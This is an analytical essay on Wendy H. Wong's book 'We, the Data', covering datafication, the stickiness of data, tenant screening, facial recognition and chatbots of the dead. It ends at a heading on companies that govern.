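# Wendy H. Wong's "We, the Data: Human Rights in the Digital Age"

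## The book, its author and its central argument

Wendy H. Wong's *We, the Data: Human Rights in the Digital Age* is about what happens to human rights once companies and governments record most of what people do. Wong, a political scientist, argues that data about people stay tied to those people, and that the values behind human rights should therefore govern how anyone collects and uses them. MIT Press published the book on 10 October 2023 as a 280-page paperback for general readers.

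Wong writes for people who have noticed how much more power data collectors have than the people the data is about, and who wonder what to do about it. She also wants to reach other scholars, and she draws on law, philosophy, sociology and computing. She thinks technologists in particular are too quick to treat fairness, justice and equality, which people have argued over for centuries, as problems that an algorithm or more data could solve.

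Wong is a professor at the University of British Columbia's Okanagan campus who spent nearly two decades studying non-governmental organisations (NGOs) before she turned to data. Her *Internal Affairs* (2012) studied seven international organisations, including Amnesty International and Oxfam, and found that NGOs gain more influence over human rights norms when they set the agenda centrally and let others carry it out. In *The Authority Trap* (2017), she and Sarah S. Stroup argued that the most prominent NGOs avoid radical positions to protect their standing. Neither book is about technology. In the Schwartz Reisman Institute for Technology and Society's interview *We, the Data* (2023), Wong says she came to the new subject through a conversation with a former adviser about what artificial intelligence was doing to human life, and because she had begun to worry after maternity leave about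 human rights and sharing personal information online. She says that when she began to read about AI, "it scared me".

### Datafication

Wong's basic term is datafication, which means the recording, analysis and archiving of people's everyday activities as digital data. A phone logs where its owner goes, a website logs how long a visitor stays, and a camera captures a face or a way of walking. She told the Schwartz Reisman Institute that the amount of such data exploded around the mid-2000s. A few years earlier, there were no smartphones, and Google did not yet track its users' behaviour as it does now.

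Wong distinguishes datafication from railways, electrification and the shipping container. Those inventions changed economies and relationships by changing what was possible. Datafication, she argues, changes people more personally because it records nearly everything they do in a day. The contrast is a little hasty, since electric light also changed when people slept and worked. But electric light did not record who used it, and Wong's case rests on who holds such records and how they use them.

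This is also why she writes about data when much of the public argument is about AI. She told UBC Okanagan that machine learning took off once companies began hoarding data, so she would manage the data and spend less effort on adjusting algorithms. She went further in an interview with the Schwartz Reisman Institute, saying that regulating data in effect regulates algorithms. That seems too strong. In the same interview, she pointed out that many decisions shape the output of a system like ChatGPT, including how to program the algorithms and what assumptions to build into the models, and a rule about data collection would not cover all of them.

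### Four values under the list of rights

The United Nations adopted the Universal Declaration of Human Rights in 1948, and it remains central to the international human rights system. René Cassin, one of its main drafters, pictured the document as a portico, the columned front of a temple. Groups of particular rights form the columns, and liberty, dignity, equality and brotherhood form the foundation. Wong treats these four values as the core of human rights, which people tend to think of as a list of particular rights, such as freedom of religion and the right to a nationality. She calls liberty "autonomy", to stress people's capacity to act, and brotherhood "community".

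Wong says that no simple definition will do for autonomy, dignity, equality or community, but she gives a rough sense of each. Autonomy means making choices and acting on them freely. Dignity is a person's worth, both as the person feels it and as it shows in how others treat them. Equality means being treated without discrimination and to at least a certain standard. Community concerns social life and membership. Wong takes from the political scientist Jack Donnelly the idea that human rights concern what people might become more than how they are now. She sees the four values together as the core that lets people live up to their potential.

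Wong starts from what human rights are for rather than from the rights themselves. International law contains dozens of rights, and she told the Schwartz Reisman Institute that how data affect any one of them may change as AI advances. A right-by-right survey could date quickly, and she wanted tools that would last longer. She also thinks policymakers spend their time repairing specific rights that have "gone wrong" in the digital age and never ask what the rights are for.

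A court applying the right to a fair trial knows roughly what to check, but it has much less guidance when it can rely only on a value such as "dignity". The values can also conflict in a single case, as they do on the doorstep in Wong's opening example.

### The argument in steps

Wong does not number the steps of her argument. In order, they run roughly like this:

1. Companies, governments and other collectors turn daily life into digital data.
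2. Those data stay tied to the people whose activity they record.
3. Human rights exist to protect autonomy, dignity, equality and community.
4. Datafication alters all four, sometimes for the better and often for the worse.
5. Human rights practice mostly misses this, because it centres on physical integrity, on what states do, and on privacy and free expression.
6. So human rights must extend to data about people, and to the companies that collect them.

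Hardly anyone will dispute the first premise. The second combines a factual claim with a moral one. Wong argues that if data stick to humans, then humans ought to stick to data, meaning that nobody should treat data about people as mere objects to sort and pool. The moral claim does not follow from the factual one, because someone could accept that an old record follows a person for years and conclude only that companies should keep better records. Wong needs the third premise to connect the two claims. In her view, the data come from people with rights, and whoever handles the data is dealing indirectly with those people.

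The fifth premise contains most of the book's criticism of existing practice, and it makes three complaints. First, human rights have so far protected bodies that act, think and learn, while the harm that data do is often invisible and hard to tie to any physical injury. Second, international law binds states and only very rarely companies, yet Wong says states have ceded leadership on datafication to Big Tech, by which she means corporations that generate and analyse massive quantities of data with machine learning, including many that are not household names. Third, the debate about rights and technology usually covers only privacy and freedom of expression. Wong is not the first to make the second complaint, and she credits the journalist Rebecca MacKinnon and the political scientist John Ruggie with calling for human rights to apply to corporations. Her own contribution is more that she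 starts from the four values and argues that they should govern data.

The meaning of "extend" in the conclusion is less clear. In places Wong wants the four values to guide how people apply the rights they already have. Elsewhere she asks for a new right to data literacy, though she presents it as an expansion of the existing right to education. A government could agree to apply existing rights in line with the four values without recognizing a right to data literacy.

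Wong writes that social, economic and political systems depend on knowing things about people and that it would be wrong to block all sharing, so she does not ask for an end to data collection. She also concedes that human rights are "far from a silver bullet", since declaring a right does not ensure that people experience it. But human rights offer a coherent logic that includes everyone, and a language in which people can claim something as their due.

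Wong sees a practical use for that language, which reflects her years with NGOs. Everyone has some stake in datafication, but each person's data are worth next to nothing to a collector that holds data on millions, so one person who gives up a device changes nothing. Organising many people takes time and money, and somebody has to put them in first. Political scientists call this a collective action problem. Wong argues that activists can take on part of the burden by setting an agenda around a shared norm, as they did in the campaigns against torture and land mines. Data are a harder case than land mines because, as she told the Schwartz Reisman Institute, algorithms sort people into groups they did not choose and usually do not know about, which leaves them without the common identity that movements have relied on.

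### The eight chapters

Wong outlines the book at the end of its first chapter.

1. "Data Are Everywhere" introduces datafication and the four values by way of a video doorbell.
2. In "Why Human Rights and Data Go Together" Wong sets out her main concepts and explains why states, once the chief targets and guardians of human rights work, have become less important.
3. "Data Rights" is about why claims based on privacy, property or a "right to be forgotten" run into trouble when data need both a person who acts and a collector who records.
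4. "Is Your Face Yours?" takes up facial recognition and what it does to all four values, dignity and equality above all.
5. In "Do We Need Human Rights When We're Dead?" Wong turns to the data people leave behind, including chatbots that imitate real people.
6. "Big Tech and Us" deals with corporations that govern, with Facebook's Oversight Board as the main case.
7. "Data Literacy, or Why We Need Libraries, Not Twitter" contains the argument for a human right to understand how and why collectors make data.
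8. "We, the Data" closes the book with future directions for technology and policy.

### The doorbell and the Madeups

In the first chapter, Wong discusses Ring, the market leader in video doorbells, which Amazon bought in 2018 for more than $1 billion. The doorbell films whoever comes to the door and lets the owner answer by phone. Wong grants that people buy these devices for good reasons, such as parcel theft and not being home to answer the door. She then invents a family, the Madeups, who live on a busy street in a big North American city. Jason works in marketing and blogs, Claire teaches mathematics, and their fifteen-year-old twins, Jack and Corey, talk Claire into buying a Ring.

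At first the whole family likes the video doorbell. Claire can see that the twins are home when she has to work late. After neighbours complain about stolen parcels, the family widens the camera's range to cover more of the pavement and shares footage on Neighbors, Ring's app for reporting suspicious activity. Then Claire counts fifty video doorbells on the ten-minute walk to the grocery shop, realises that together they record everyone who uses the street, and wants her family's removed.

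Jason makes a good case for keeping the doorbell camera. The family is doing nothing wrong, the camera sees only what people do in the open, and it may help to catch thieves and trespassers and keep the twins safe. Claire's complaint, as Wong tells it, rests mostly on discomfort. Jack adds that there are dozens of other cameras on the route, so switching this one off would leave the surveillance in place and reduce the family's expensive device to an ordinary doorbell. Claire's reply is about who gets to choose, since most of the people in the footage never installed a camera and some cannot reach public transport without walking past the cameras. Corey answers Jack that somebody has to be the first to switch one off.

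The doorbell story bears on all four values, though Wong does not go through them one at a time. The clearest is autonomy, because the owner decides whether to film, while passers-by can avoid the camera only by taking another street, which probably has doorbells too. The story also concerns equality, because the cameras do not film everyone alike. Claire notices that they mostly catch children, people visiting local services, and people who have to walk or take public transport to work. The effect on community is mixed, since sharing footage makes the Madeups feel more neighbourly, but the same network makes the street feel oppressive to Claire. Dignity is the hardest value to connect to a doorbell. The best argument for the connection is that a stranger's face and gait become material for other people's suspicions, in a clip that an owner with a subscription can download and keep indefinitely.

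Wong told the Schwartz Reisman Institute that people who believe they have nothing to hide respond "So what?" to an argument from privacy alone, and Jason responds that way. The four values give Claire more to say than "it feels wrong", but they do not settle the quarrel, because Jason can appeal to community and to his children's freedom to walk home safely. Wong sides with Claire, writing that technologies of this sort, which sometimes feel wrong, "are indeed wrong". Her chapter has no evidence on whether doorbells reduce theft, which a fair weighing would need. Its strongest point is that each household decides privately and for decent reasons, but the combined effect of many such decisions falls on people who had no part in them.

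The footage can also reach more people than owners may expect. Wong reports that Ring had partnerships with 1,800 or more law enforcement agencies in the United States, and with a few fire departments. Police promoted the Neighbors app, and Ring supplied free doorbells, maps of its users and a portal for asking owners for video without a warrant. After repeated criticism, in 2021 Ring began requiring police to post their requests publicly in the app, though they could still take a warrant to Ring if an owner refused. The figure of 1,800 was low by the time the book came out, since Amazon had told a US senator in 2022 that 2,161 agencies were enrolled in Neighbors (Fortune, 2022).

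Police can still ask owners for video in 2026, but Ring is phasing in a default encryption system that deletes the company's copy of the keys after 24 hours. Gil (2026), in *Ring Says Its New Encryption System Could Make It Harder for Police*, reports that for videos under this system, a warrant served on Ring would produce only account details and encrypted files. Ring's optional face recognition feature, Familiar Faces, can send owners an alert naming a visitor they have labelled. Biometric Update's *Amazon Ring sued over facial recognition feature* describes a proposed class action by a Virginia man who says that cameras at the homes of friends and family took his facial data without his consent. Amazon and Ring have asked the court to dismiss the case. Kimery (2026), in *Amazon and Ring seek dismissal of Familiar Faces biometric privacy lawsuit*, reports that they argue the plaintiffs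 have not shown that the system processed their own faces.

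## Why nobody fully owns data about people

Wong thinks that data about people do not simply belong to those people or to the companies holding them, and she avoids phrases like "your data". The Virginia man suing Ring says that other people's cameras took his facial data without his consent. Most people would also call the data his, as though data about a face belonged to the person with that face. Wong bases her view on what such data are like, which she sums up in the word "stickiness".

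### Four reasons data stick

Wong calls data "sticky" because they stay attached to the people they describe. She gives four reasons for this.

Data are mundane because they record ordinary things like walking, taking a bus, typing a search, or even a heartbeat. Nobody can give these up to avoid leaving a record.

Data about people are also effectively permanent. Wong allows that somebody may delete a record, but the data source, meaning the person whose activity was recorded, cannot find out where every copy went. A doorbell camera's clip may disappear from the manufacturer's servers while the camera's owner keeps a copy on a laptop.

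Data are linked because collectors sort, pool, sell and recombine them, so a record made for one purpose ends up being used for another. The Markup's *When Zombie Data Costs You a Home* (2020) describes how Brian Miller applied for a flat eleven years after leaving an Arizona prison, and his background report listed 26 felonies he had never committed. According to his lawsuit, the screening company took them from the prison system's public website, where they were listed as disciplinary infractions. Miller said one of them, "sexual harassment", was for telling an officer to kiss his backside.

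Finally, data are co-created. A piece of data about a person exists only because that person did something and somebody else chose to record it. In *Data protection beyond data rights*, Jamie Duncan (2023), a researcher who has since written with Wong, gives the example of a Netflix viewer who hovers over one programme before choosing another. The hesitation becomes data only because other people have built a system to record it.

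Wong distinguishes this stickiness from the ease of copying and moving digital data. A weather reading is also easy to copy, but it does not stick to anyone. The two ideas overlap, though, because permanence and linkage both depend heavily on easy copying, and Wong herself explains linkage partly by saying that data are easy to transfer. She calls co-creation perhaps the stickiest property of all, but it explains why it is hard to say whose record something is, while the other three properties explain why a record keeps affecting someone. If a company deleted a record the next morning, the record would still have had two makers, but it would not have stuck to anyone for long.

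### Aldaco and Johnson

Wong's two real cases come from tenant screening, the background checks landlords buy before renting out a flat. The Markup reports an estimate that nine in ten US landlords use these checks.

Rafaela Aldaco, a single mother of two, had won a place in a housing programme near Chicago for women at risk of homelessness, which would have helped with her rent and old debts. When she went to collect the keys, staff told her that a report from the screening company RentGrow showed a battery offence from almost twenty years earlier, when she was 18. She had pleaded guilty after an altercation with her boyfriend at the time, and the court had dismissed the charge after she did community service and completed six months' probation. Aldaco lost her place in the programme and put her belongings in storage. She later sued RentGrow, but the suit failed.

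Wong writes that the courts had expunged the record and that other databases had kept it. But according to the appeal judgment, Easterbrook's *Aldaco v. RentGrow, Inc* (2019), Aldaco could have had the record expunged but never asked the court, and dismissing a charge does not erase the record of it. The federal law on background reports bars companies from reporting most adverse information after seven years, except for convictions, and the court held that a guilty plea counts as a conviction under that law. RentGrow misreported the sentence as sixty months instead of six, but this made no difference because the landlord rejected anyone with any record of battery or assault. Aldaco had told RentGrow, falsely, that the record was not hers, so the company had a duty to recheck only that.

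Aldaco's record had not been expunged, the company reported it lawfully, and a landlord with a blanket rule turned Aldaco down. The record still counted against Aldaco at least as much because of a statute and a letting policy as because of anything peculiar to digital data. Helen Stokes, whose lawsuit The Markup also describes, is a better example of what Wong has in mind. Stokes said that two senior living centres rejected her over old arrests after she had got the records expunged. RealPage, the screening company she sued, paid more than $1 million in 2018 to settle the class action.

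Kirchner and Goldstein (2020), in *How Automated Background Checks Freeze Out Renters*, report that when Samantha Johnson tried to rent a flat in Oregon in 2018, the landlord's background check returned charges of burglary and domestic assault in Minnesota, selling methamphetamine in Kentucky and a string of others. None of the charges were hers. The screening software had merged her records with those of five other women, one of whom was in jail at the time. Johnson got a home after persuading a landlord in person that the report was wrong.

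Wong says both cases involve autonomy, since each woman found it harder to move about in the world. Aldaco's also involves dignity, because an offence from her youth continued to define her after she had done what the court asked. The contrast between the two cases raises the issue of equality. Wong argues that the stickiness of data affects people unevenly, because race, class and occupation can make it worse, and because some people are better placed than others to get a human to hear them once software has screened them out.

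The unevenness is real, but these two cases are weak evidence of it. Johnson could show that the record belonged to someone else, while Aldaco's record was her own and her landlord's rule allowed no explanation, however good. Work on the screening industry as a whole provides better evidence. Planetizen's *Tenant Screening* (2025), summarising an investigation by the housing magazine Shelterforce, reports that the tools particularly exclude Black, Latino and low-income renters and people with housing vouchers, often for reasons with little bearing on whether they can pay. Sarah Lageson, a sociologist interviewed by The Markup, points out that people need stable housing to recover from past mistakes, so refusing them a home over an old record makes their lives even less stable.

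Wong thinks regulation could make data less sticky, and Pennsylvania has done this with court records. Its courts sell their records in bulk to data brokers, the companies that trade in personal information. Since 2010 they have also sent the brokers free weekly updates, which include expungements. Brokers must, by contract, apply the updates, and the courts audit them at random and cut off those that fail. A legal aid lawyer in Philadelphia told The Markup that expunged and sealed cases now seldom appear on private background checks there, even though the state has sealed more than 35 million cases since 2018. Other states could not easily copy the scheme, because it depends on unusually centralised court records. But whether data is "effectively permanent" evidently depends on who keeps track of the copies and how they can penalise brokers who ignore them.

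### Source, collector and owner

In her third chapter, Wong considers who can claim data about people. She argues that the source and the collector co-create the data, because a record requires both something to record and someone to record it. Since each supplies only part of what is needed, neither has what Wong calls "full claim" on the data. She concludes that a scheme of data rights that ignores this will fall short on autonomy and dignity, and she applies this conclusion to three existing approaches.

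Supporters of treating data as property hope that people could then sell the data about themselves, withhold them or sue over them. But property needs an identifiable owner, and Wong says that co-created data have no clear owner, even where there is a clear harm. The same reasoning counts against companies' claims to ownership. She objects to describing data as oil, dust or exhaust, which makes them sound like something anyone can pick up. Duncan notes that in many jurisdictions data have no formal status as property, and whoever physically holds them ends up as the owner in practice. Refusing to name an owner therefore benefits the collector, who keeps possession of the data.

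Privacy is hard to apply to data about people for a different reason. Duncan traces the classic form of privacy, a right to be let alone and to control what others learn about one's affairs, to an 1890 article by the American lawyers Samuel Warren and Louis Brandeis. That right works best for something a person already has and can keep back, like a diary. When a viewer pauses a Netflix programme, Netflix makes the record, so it was never the viewer's alone. Keeping one's own data back may also not help much, because a company can infer a person's habits from the data of similar people who did share theirs.

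The right to be forgotten lets people have organisations delete data about them, and European data protection law includes a version of it. Aldaco's story seems to call for this right, and Wong asks when people should be allowed to move past their pasts. But she doubts that demanding deletion is enough. People have to know who holds their data, which is unlikely because data persists and gets linked with other data. Pennsylvania's courts achieved more than any individual could because they knew which brokers had bought their files. And once a collector has used a record to make predictions about a whole group, deleting the record does not undo the predictions.

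The weak point in Wong's argument is the step from "co-created" to "not owned". Two songwriters can share a copyright, so a song can have owners even when neither has a full claim to it. Making something together also does not settle who owns it. A photographer usually holds the copyright in a portrait, although neither the photographer nor the sitter could have made it alone. Co-creation shows at most that neither side may claim everything. It does not show that data has no clear owner, as Wong concludes, or that ownership is the wrong idea.

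Duncan starts from the same premise but reaches the opposite conclusion, arguing that data made this way give rise to both individual and collective claims. Some of these claims are moral ("I object to this") and some are economic ("I deserve to be compensated for this"). Duncan examines organisations that would press such claims for many people at once, such as data trusts, cooperatives and unions. Some would negotiate limits on how collectors use members' data, some would bargain for payment, and others would build their own data storage systems.

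First Nations in Canada already use the language of ownership in their principles for data about their communities, which are ownership, control, access and possession. In parliamentary testimony on openparliament.ca, one witness said strong data governance of this kind had made a data-sharing agreement with a province possible. Unlike a single user clicking "I agree", the owner in that case is a community with its own institutions.

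### What one person's data are worth

A better argument against individual ownership builds on Wong's point that a collector with data on millions of people loses little without one person's. In *Why data about people are so hard to govern*, Wong, Duncan and Lake (2025) say that any single data point adds close to zero value to the data a collector already has. People therefore have little bargaining power. A company has no reason to offer one person better terms, while a person who refuses the terms may lose a service that is hard to do without. Legal title to the data would not change this, because the company would still barely need any one person's data.

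Two other features make the imbalance worse. The collector with the most data can get more accurate and useful results from them, so a few giants tend to dominate the market. The data also become valuable when combined with algorithms that the companies own, so the sources could not easily use the data themselves even if they got them back. Wong and her co-authors conclude that private solutions do not work. They doubt that public ones will suffice either, because they expect companies to turn their market power into political power. They argue that some form of collective governance is needed, and they examine one effort of each kind: Apple's privacy labels for apps (private), the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (public), and the First Nations Information Governance Centre in Canada (collective).

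The near-zero figure fits advertising and machine learning better than it fits tenant screening, where a landlord who orders a report on Aldaco pays for her record specifically. Data can also matter much more to the person it describes than to the company that collects it. Aldaco lost a home because of one line in a database. In both markets, the person in the data has little to bargain with, because advertisers can do without any one individual and a landlord can choose another applicant.

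The legal scholar Salomé Viljoen also rejects individual ownership, mainly because data about one person are used on others. In *A Relational Theory of Data Governance* (2021), she argues that the big technology companies collect data primarily to learn how people relate to one another across a population. They can then apply what they learn to anyone who shares the relevant features, including people who never gave them any data. She separates harm to the data's source from harm to third parties, which she calls social informational harm. Johnson's case partly resembles third-party harm, since data from other women's lives harmed her. This is awkward for Wong's emphasis on co-creation, because Johnson had as strong a complaint as anyone even though she had no part in creating the charges on her report.

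Viljoen sorts proposals for reform into two camps. One would let people own their data and sell them as they wish, and the other treats data as an extension of the self and would strengthen people's fundamental rights over them. She thinks both fail because they give individuals claims and remedies that cannot represent everyone else with an interest in the data. Part of this criticism applies to Wong. She asks readers to think of data as "part of us", which is close to the second camp, but she also insists that data are collective and includes equality and community among her four values.

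Wong and Viljoen differ most over what should replace individual control. Viljoen wants democratic institutions to govern many kinds of data as a collective resource, weighing conflicting interests and accepting that some people will lose. This could allow useful data collection that requiring individual consent would block. Wong wants people's claims to rest on human rights, which everyone holds. Viljoen's proposal deals better with ordinary trade-offs, such as how much a city should know about its residents' journeys, while Wong's is stronger where a majority would vote to watch a minority. The two proposals are compatible, and a democratic body that governed data would need some limits on what it could do to the people the data describe.

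### From subject to stakeholder

Wong's own answer to the question of who people are in relation to data is the "data stakeholder". She arrives at it by rejecting the alternatives. Laws and technology companies usually speak of the "data subject", the person whom the data describe. To a political scientist the word suggests someone under a ruler, with little or no part in making the law, and Wong thinks it encourages people to feel that collection is something that just happens to them. (Viljoen uses "data subject" throughout while arguing for far more democratic control, so the term cannot do all that much damage.)

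Wong considers the term "data citizen", since citizens take part in making rules. But citizenship is a relationship with a state, and she argues that states have let corporations take the lead, and people are not citizens of a company like Amazon. She associates the term "consumer" with companies and with Western habits of thinking about individuals in markets. Consumers can refuse a product, but one person's refusal achieves little. An owner would need a full claim to the data, which nobody has because data is co-created. Owning shares in the companies is no substitute, since not everyone can afford them.

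Being a stakeholder, by contrast, requires neither a passport nor money. In *Does privacy exist anymore?*, an interview with The Creative Process, Wong says that people are stakeholders because data cannot exist without them. In the book she adds that everyone has a stake because datafication reaches everyone, and that human rights entitle them to act on that stake. The second reason is stronger because it also covers Johnson. Wong wants stakeholders to help rewrite the terms on which collectors use data about people.

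It is unclear how much power being a stakeholder gives people. Companies have long consulted people they call stakeholders and then done as they pleased, and a right to a say is weaker than a vote or a veto. Co-creation also gives the collector a stake. If a tenant wants a record deleted and a screening company wants to keep it, calling both of them stakeholders does not settle the dispute. Wong needs the four values to settle it, along with an institution that can apply them.

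### Why it should matter that data stick

Nuruddin Al Akbar, who teaches politics at Universitas Diponegoro in Indonesia, thinks this argument has a gap. In *Kolonisasi Kewargaan Digital* (2026), a review of the book, he grants that Wong shows how data attach to people. But he objects that stickiness only describes the attachment and does not fully explain why it should carry so much moral and political weight. Many things, such as a nickname or a regional accent, stick to people without raising a question of human rights.

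Al Akbar would fill the gap with the philosophy of Maurice Merleau-Ponty, who held that people experience the world through their bodies and that the mind is never separate from the body. A location history or sleep record is then a trace of someone's bodily life, and a company that trades in such records trades in part of that life. On this view, data deserve protection even when nobody uses them to do harm, because they extend the person.

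Wong could give a simpler reply, since her moral argument already relies on the four values. A sticky record matters when it narrows people's choices, ties their worth to something they did at 18, exposes some groups more than others, or changes how neighbours deal with one another. Wong herself links stickiness to the values in roughly this way, connecting stickiness in general with the loss of independent choice, and permanence and linkage with dignity. She also says that people ought not to be treated as means for profit, a moral premise that doesn't depend on comparing data to gum on a shoe.

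On this reply, data matter because of what they do to people's autonomy, dignity, equality and community, so it is hard to object to a record that sits unused on a server and affects nobody, except as a risk. Al Akbar's version covers that record, but it also covers a great deal else, including a shopkeeper's memory of a regular customer, which is also a trace of lived experience. Nor does it easily explain Johnson's case. The burglary in Minnesota was no part of her life, and the report was wrong because it gave a landlord reason to think it was.

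## Three cases: facial recognition, chatbots of the dead and Meta's Oversight Board

In chapters 4 to 6, Wong applies the four values to software that recognises faces, chatbots that imitate the dead, and Meta, which decides what billions of people may post. Facial recognition fits her argument about stickiness most closely. A court record can be attached to the wrong Samantha Johnson, but people carry their faces everywhere and hardly anyone can change theirs.

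### Faces

Facial recognition software finds a face in an image and turns its features into a string of numbers, often called a template. It then scores how closely that template resembles others. An airport may compare a traveller with one passport photograph, while police may compare an unknown person with millions of stored faces. The operator sets the score that counts as a match, and lowering it produces more correct matches but also more false ones. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Facial Recognition Technology*, researchers in the 1960s mapped features by hand, and their computers could recognise up to ten faces.

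Wong told the Schwartz Reisman Institute that it is "kind of strange" to call a face a private piece of someone. People show their faces to everyone they pass. She had written about this in a 2021 essay, which LLRX republished as *As U.S. Capitol investigators use facial recognition, it begs the question*. One of her examples was Cadillac Fairview, a property company that hid cameras in the directories of 12 Canadian shopping malls. The cameras captured five million images, and software estimated shoppers' age and gender. The company deleted the images, but a third party kept the data generated from them. When a member of parliament said that people have a right to go out without anyone photographing or tracking them, Wong replied that no such right exists. She wrote that the problem was consent, not a violation of privacy rights.

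That distinction is too neat, because Canadian privacy law is largely about consent, and the country's privacy commissioner found that the company had broken that law. The computer scientist Joy Buolamwini takes nearly the opposite view to Wong in TIME's *The Face Is the Final Frontier of Privacy* (2023), warning that travellers who let an airport scan their faces give up privacy without realising it. But the two views can be reconciled. Hundreds of strangers can see a shopper's face, but almost none of them know who the shopper is. Recognition software removes that anonymity, and "privacy" is a reasonable word for what the shopper loses, even if the face was never a secret.

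Wong thinks facial recognition affects all four values. She connects it with dignity because faces are personal and central to how people understand human worth, and with equality because the systems have worked less well for some races and genders. The spread of these systems among companies and governments threatens autonomy, and using them against particular groups could harm community.

Dignity is the least developed of these. Plenty of people unlock their phones with their faces and do not feel demeaned, so turning a face into numbers cannot be an insult in itself. What someone does with the numbers matters more. In *On data's 'practical immortality'*, a review of the book, the writer Jessica Poon lists "AI gaydar", software that supposedly infers sexual orientation, among the book's subjects. Software that guesses something so intimate from a photograph, and may guess wrong, is a much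 better example of an affront to dignity than a phone lock.

The evidence on equality is stronger. In *Gender Shades* (2018), Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru tested how accurately three commercial programs labeled gender in 1,270 photographs of members of parliament from three African and three European countries. The programs got at most 0.8% of lighter-skinned men wrong, but the worst of them got 34.7% of darker-skinned women wrong. These figures are now out of date, and they measure errors in labeling gender rather than in identifying people, though writers often cite them as if the two were the same.

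A more recent test did measure identification. In December 2025, Britain's National Physical Laboratory reported on the software that UK police use to search their national database. At a low match setting, the software wrongly returned a candidate in 0.04% of searches for white people, 4.0% for Asian people and 5.5% for Black people. For Black women the figure was 9.9%. A stricter setting would reduce such errors but would also miss more of the people police are looking for.

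Errors like these can lead to wrongful arrests. Detroit police arrested Robert Williams in 2020 after an algorithm from DataWorks Plus misidentified him. Having an officer check each match may not be enough to prevent such arrests. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *Face Recognition Performance, Bias, and the Limits of Technical Fixes*, the software is often more accurate than people are, and it tends to fail on difficult images, where people may be unable to correct it.

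Better software could remove the bias in facial recognition, but a system that recognised everyone equally well would also be better at identifying everyone who attended a demonstration. Removing the bias would therefore weaken the objection based on equality while strengthening those based on autonomy and community, which is a good reason for Wong to work with several values.

Facial recognition also illustrates Wong's claim that data are collective. In the month of Williams's arrest, the journalist Kashmir Hill revealed that the start-up Clearview AI was collecting selfies and profile pictures for police searches. The legal scholar Levendowski (2022) reports that Clearview copied three billion photographs in less than three years, without asking the people in them, and built tools for 600 police departments. Wong told the Schwartz Reisman Institute that Hill's work on Clearview and on MegaFace,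 a research dataset of photographs from the website Flickr, helped her while she was writing. In *Origins and Endpoints*, the artist and researcher Adam Harvey calls face recognition a collective technology because an algorithm learns to tell people apart only by training on millions of faces. Someone who posted holiday photographs may therefore have helped build a system that police later use on a stranger.

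The values give less help in deciding when police should be allowed to use facial recognition. *Is Facial Recognition a Useful Public Safety Tool or Something Sinister?*, published by Reason, reports that US police have run nearly a million Clearview searches, some of them to identify suspects in the 2021 Capitol riot, and that New Orleans police used faulty matches to arrest an innocent Black man. In her essay, Wong admitted she felt a sense of justice when the technology was used on the rioters, then asked "at what cost?" A judge could not use dignity and autonomy to explain why police may search for people who stormed a parliament but not for people who marched past it. The judge would need a rule about who may search, for whom and for what purpose.

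The European Union now has some rules of this kind. Since February 2025, its AI Act has banned the untargeted scraping of faces from the internet or security cameras to build recognition databases, which is how Clearview built its own. The act also bans systems that use biometric data to infer a person's sexual orientation, and it limits live facial recognition by police in public places to a short list of purposes, such as finding missing people and suspects in serious crimes.

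### The dead

Chapter 5 is about what happens to people's data after they die. In 2016 the journalist James Vlahos began building the Dadbot, a chatbot of his dying father, with his father's permission. Poon reports from the book that Vlahos collected 91,970 words and designed conversations about his father's childhood, marriage and career. He included his father's favourite insults, such as "hot dribbling spit" in response to self-promotion, and wanted the Dadbot to stop joking if the user seemed sad.

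Vlahos later launched HereAfter AI, which offers something similar to other families. JURIST's *Ghostbots, the Quest for Digital Immortality and the Law* (2022) points out that the company's customers sign an agreement while they are alive. This agreement distinguishes the service from a "ghostbot" that a company might build by mining a dead person's messages and posts without specific consent.

Wong's other example is the hologram of Robert Kardashian that appeared at his daughter Kim's fortieth birthday celebrations in 2020. The culture magazine Dazed reports that he died in 2003, when she was 22. Her husband, Kanye West, commissioned the hologram. The director of the company that produced it called it a "holographic resurrection", according to NYU ITP, a technology and arts programme at New York University. The hologram called West, whom Kim had married after her father's death, "the most,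 most, most, most, most genius man in the whole world".

Consent is not simple even for the Dadbot, though Vlahos could ask his father and West could not ask his father-in-law. Vlahos's father agreed to a particular project by someone he trusted, at a time when people had to design such a bot's conversations by hand. A current language model trained on the same 91,970 words could produce sentences he never said, on subjects he never discussed. His permission in 2016 doesn't show whether he would have liked that, and he can no longer withdraw it.

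Wong sees dignity and autonomy as the main values at stake, and she asks in her chapter title whether people need human rights when they are dead. The difficulty is that a right normally belongs to someone. The Universal Declaration opens with the statement that all human beings are born free and equal, and none of its articles deals with the dead. Epicurus argued that death cannot harm the person who dies, because nobody is left to suffer it. If he is right, only the living have interests here, including relatives whom a bot might comfort, upset or exploit, and people who worry about what others will do with their data after they die.

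The philosopher Joel Feinberg disagreed, arguing in *Harm to Others* (1984) that some interests survive the person who had them, such as an interest in a good reputation or in what happens to one's children. Someone who spreads lies about a dead woman harms the woman she was when alive, who cared about her name. This view has its own problem of explaining how an event can harm someone who no longer exists when it happens. But it fits the way most people think about wills and deathbed promises, which they would feel bound to keep even if nobody else could find out.

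Wong can make her case without settling this debate. If people's autonomy includes deciding what happens to their bodies and possessions after death, it can also include deciding whether anyone may build a chatbot from their messages, and they hold that right while alive. The argument works well for people who leave instructions, but less well for someone like Robert Kardashian, who died before the question could reasonably occur to him. Others have to guess what he would have wanted, and the people best placed to guess often have their own wishes.

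*Automating Digital Afterlives* argues that automated performances after someone's death do not continue that person's identity or self-presentation. This is awkward for Wong, who asks readers to think of data as part of us, because animating Robert Kardashian's likeness does not bring back any part of him. It does not remove her moral objection, though, because an imitation can wrong someone without being part of them, just as a forged letter can wrong the person whose signature it bears.

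Wong writes that people currently have no way to opt out of posthumous uses of data about them. This slightly overstates the problem, since Google and Facebook both let users arrange for their accounts to be deleted after death. But these settings don't delete messages on a friend's phone or copies that other companies hold, so her complaint is fair for most of what a person leaves behind. In the Schwartz Reisman Institute's *A new generation reflects on data and human rights*, one student recalls Wong going further at the book's launch, saying that new human rights must be created to start a debate about what is acceptable.

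One family has since used such an imitation in court. The University of Colorado Boulder (2025) describes how relatives of a man shot dead in a road rage incident showed an AI avatar of him delivering a statement that forgave his killer. His sister wrote the statement, so even if she judged his character perfectly, the court heard her belief about him in something like his voice.

The law has begun to deal with this, mainly for famous people. Since January 2025, a California statute has required permission from the rights holders, usually the heirs, before anyone uses a digital replica of a dead celebrity in a film or sound recording, with exceptions for uses such as news and satire. It covers only people whose name, voice or likeness had commercial value, so it would not protect most people whose relatives turn their messages into a chatbot. The EU's data protection regulation does not apply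 to the dead, although member states may make their own rules.

### Companies that govern

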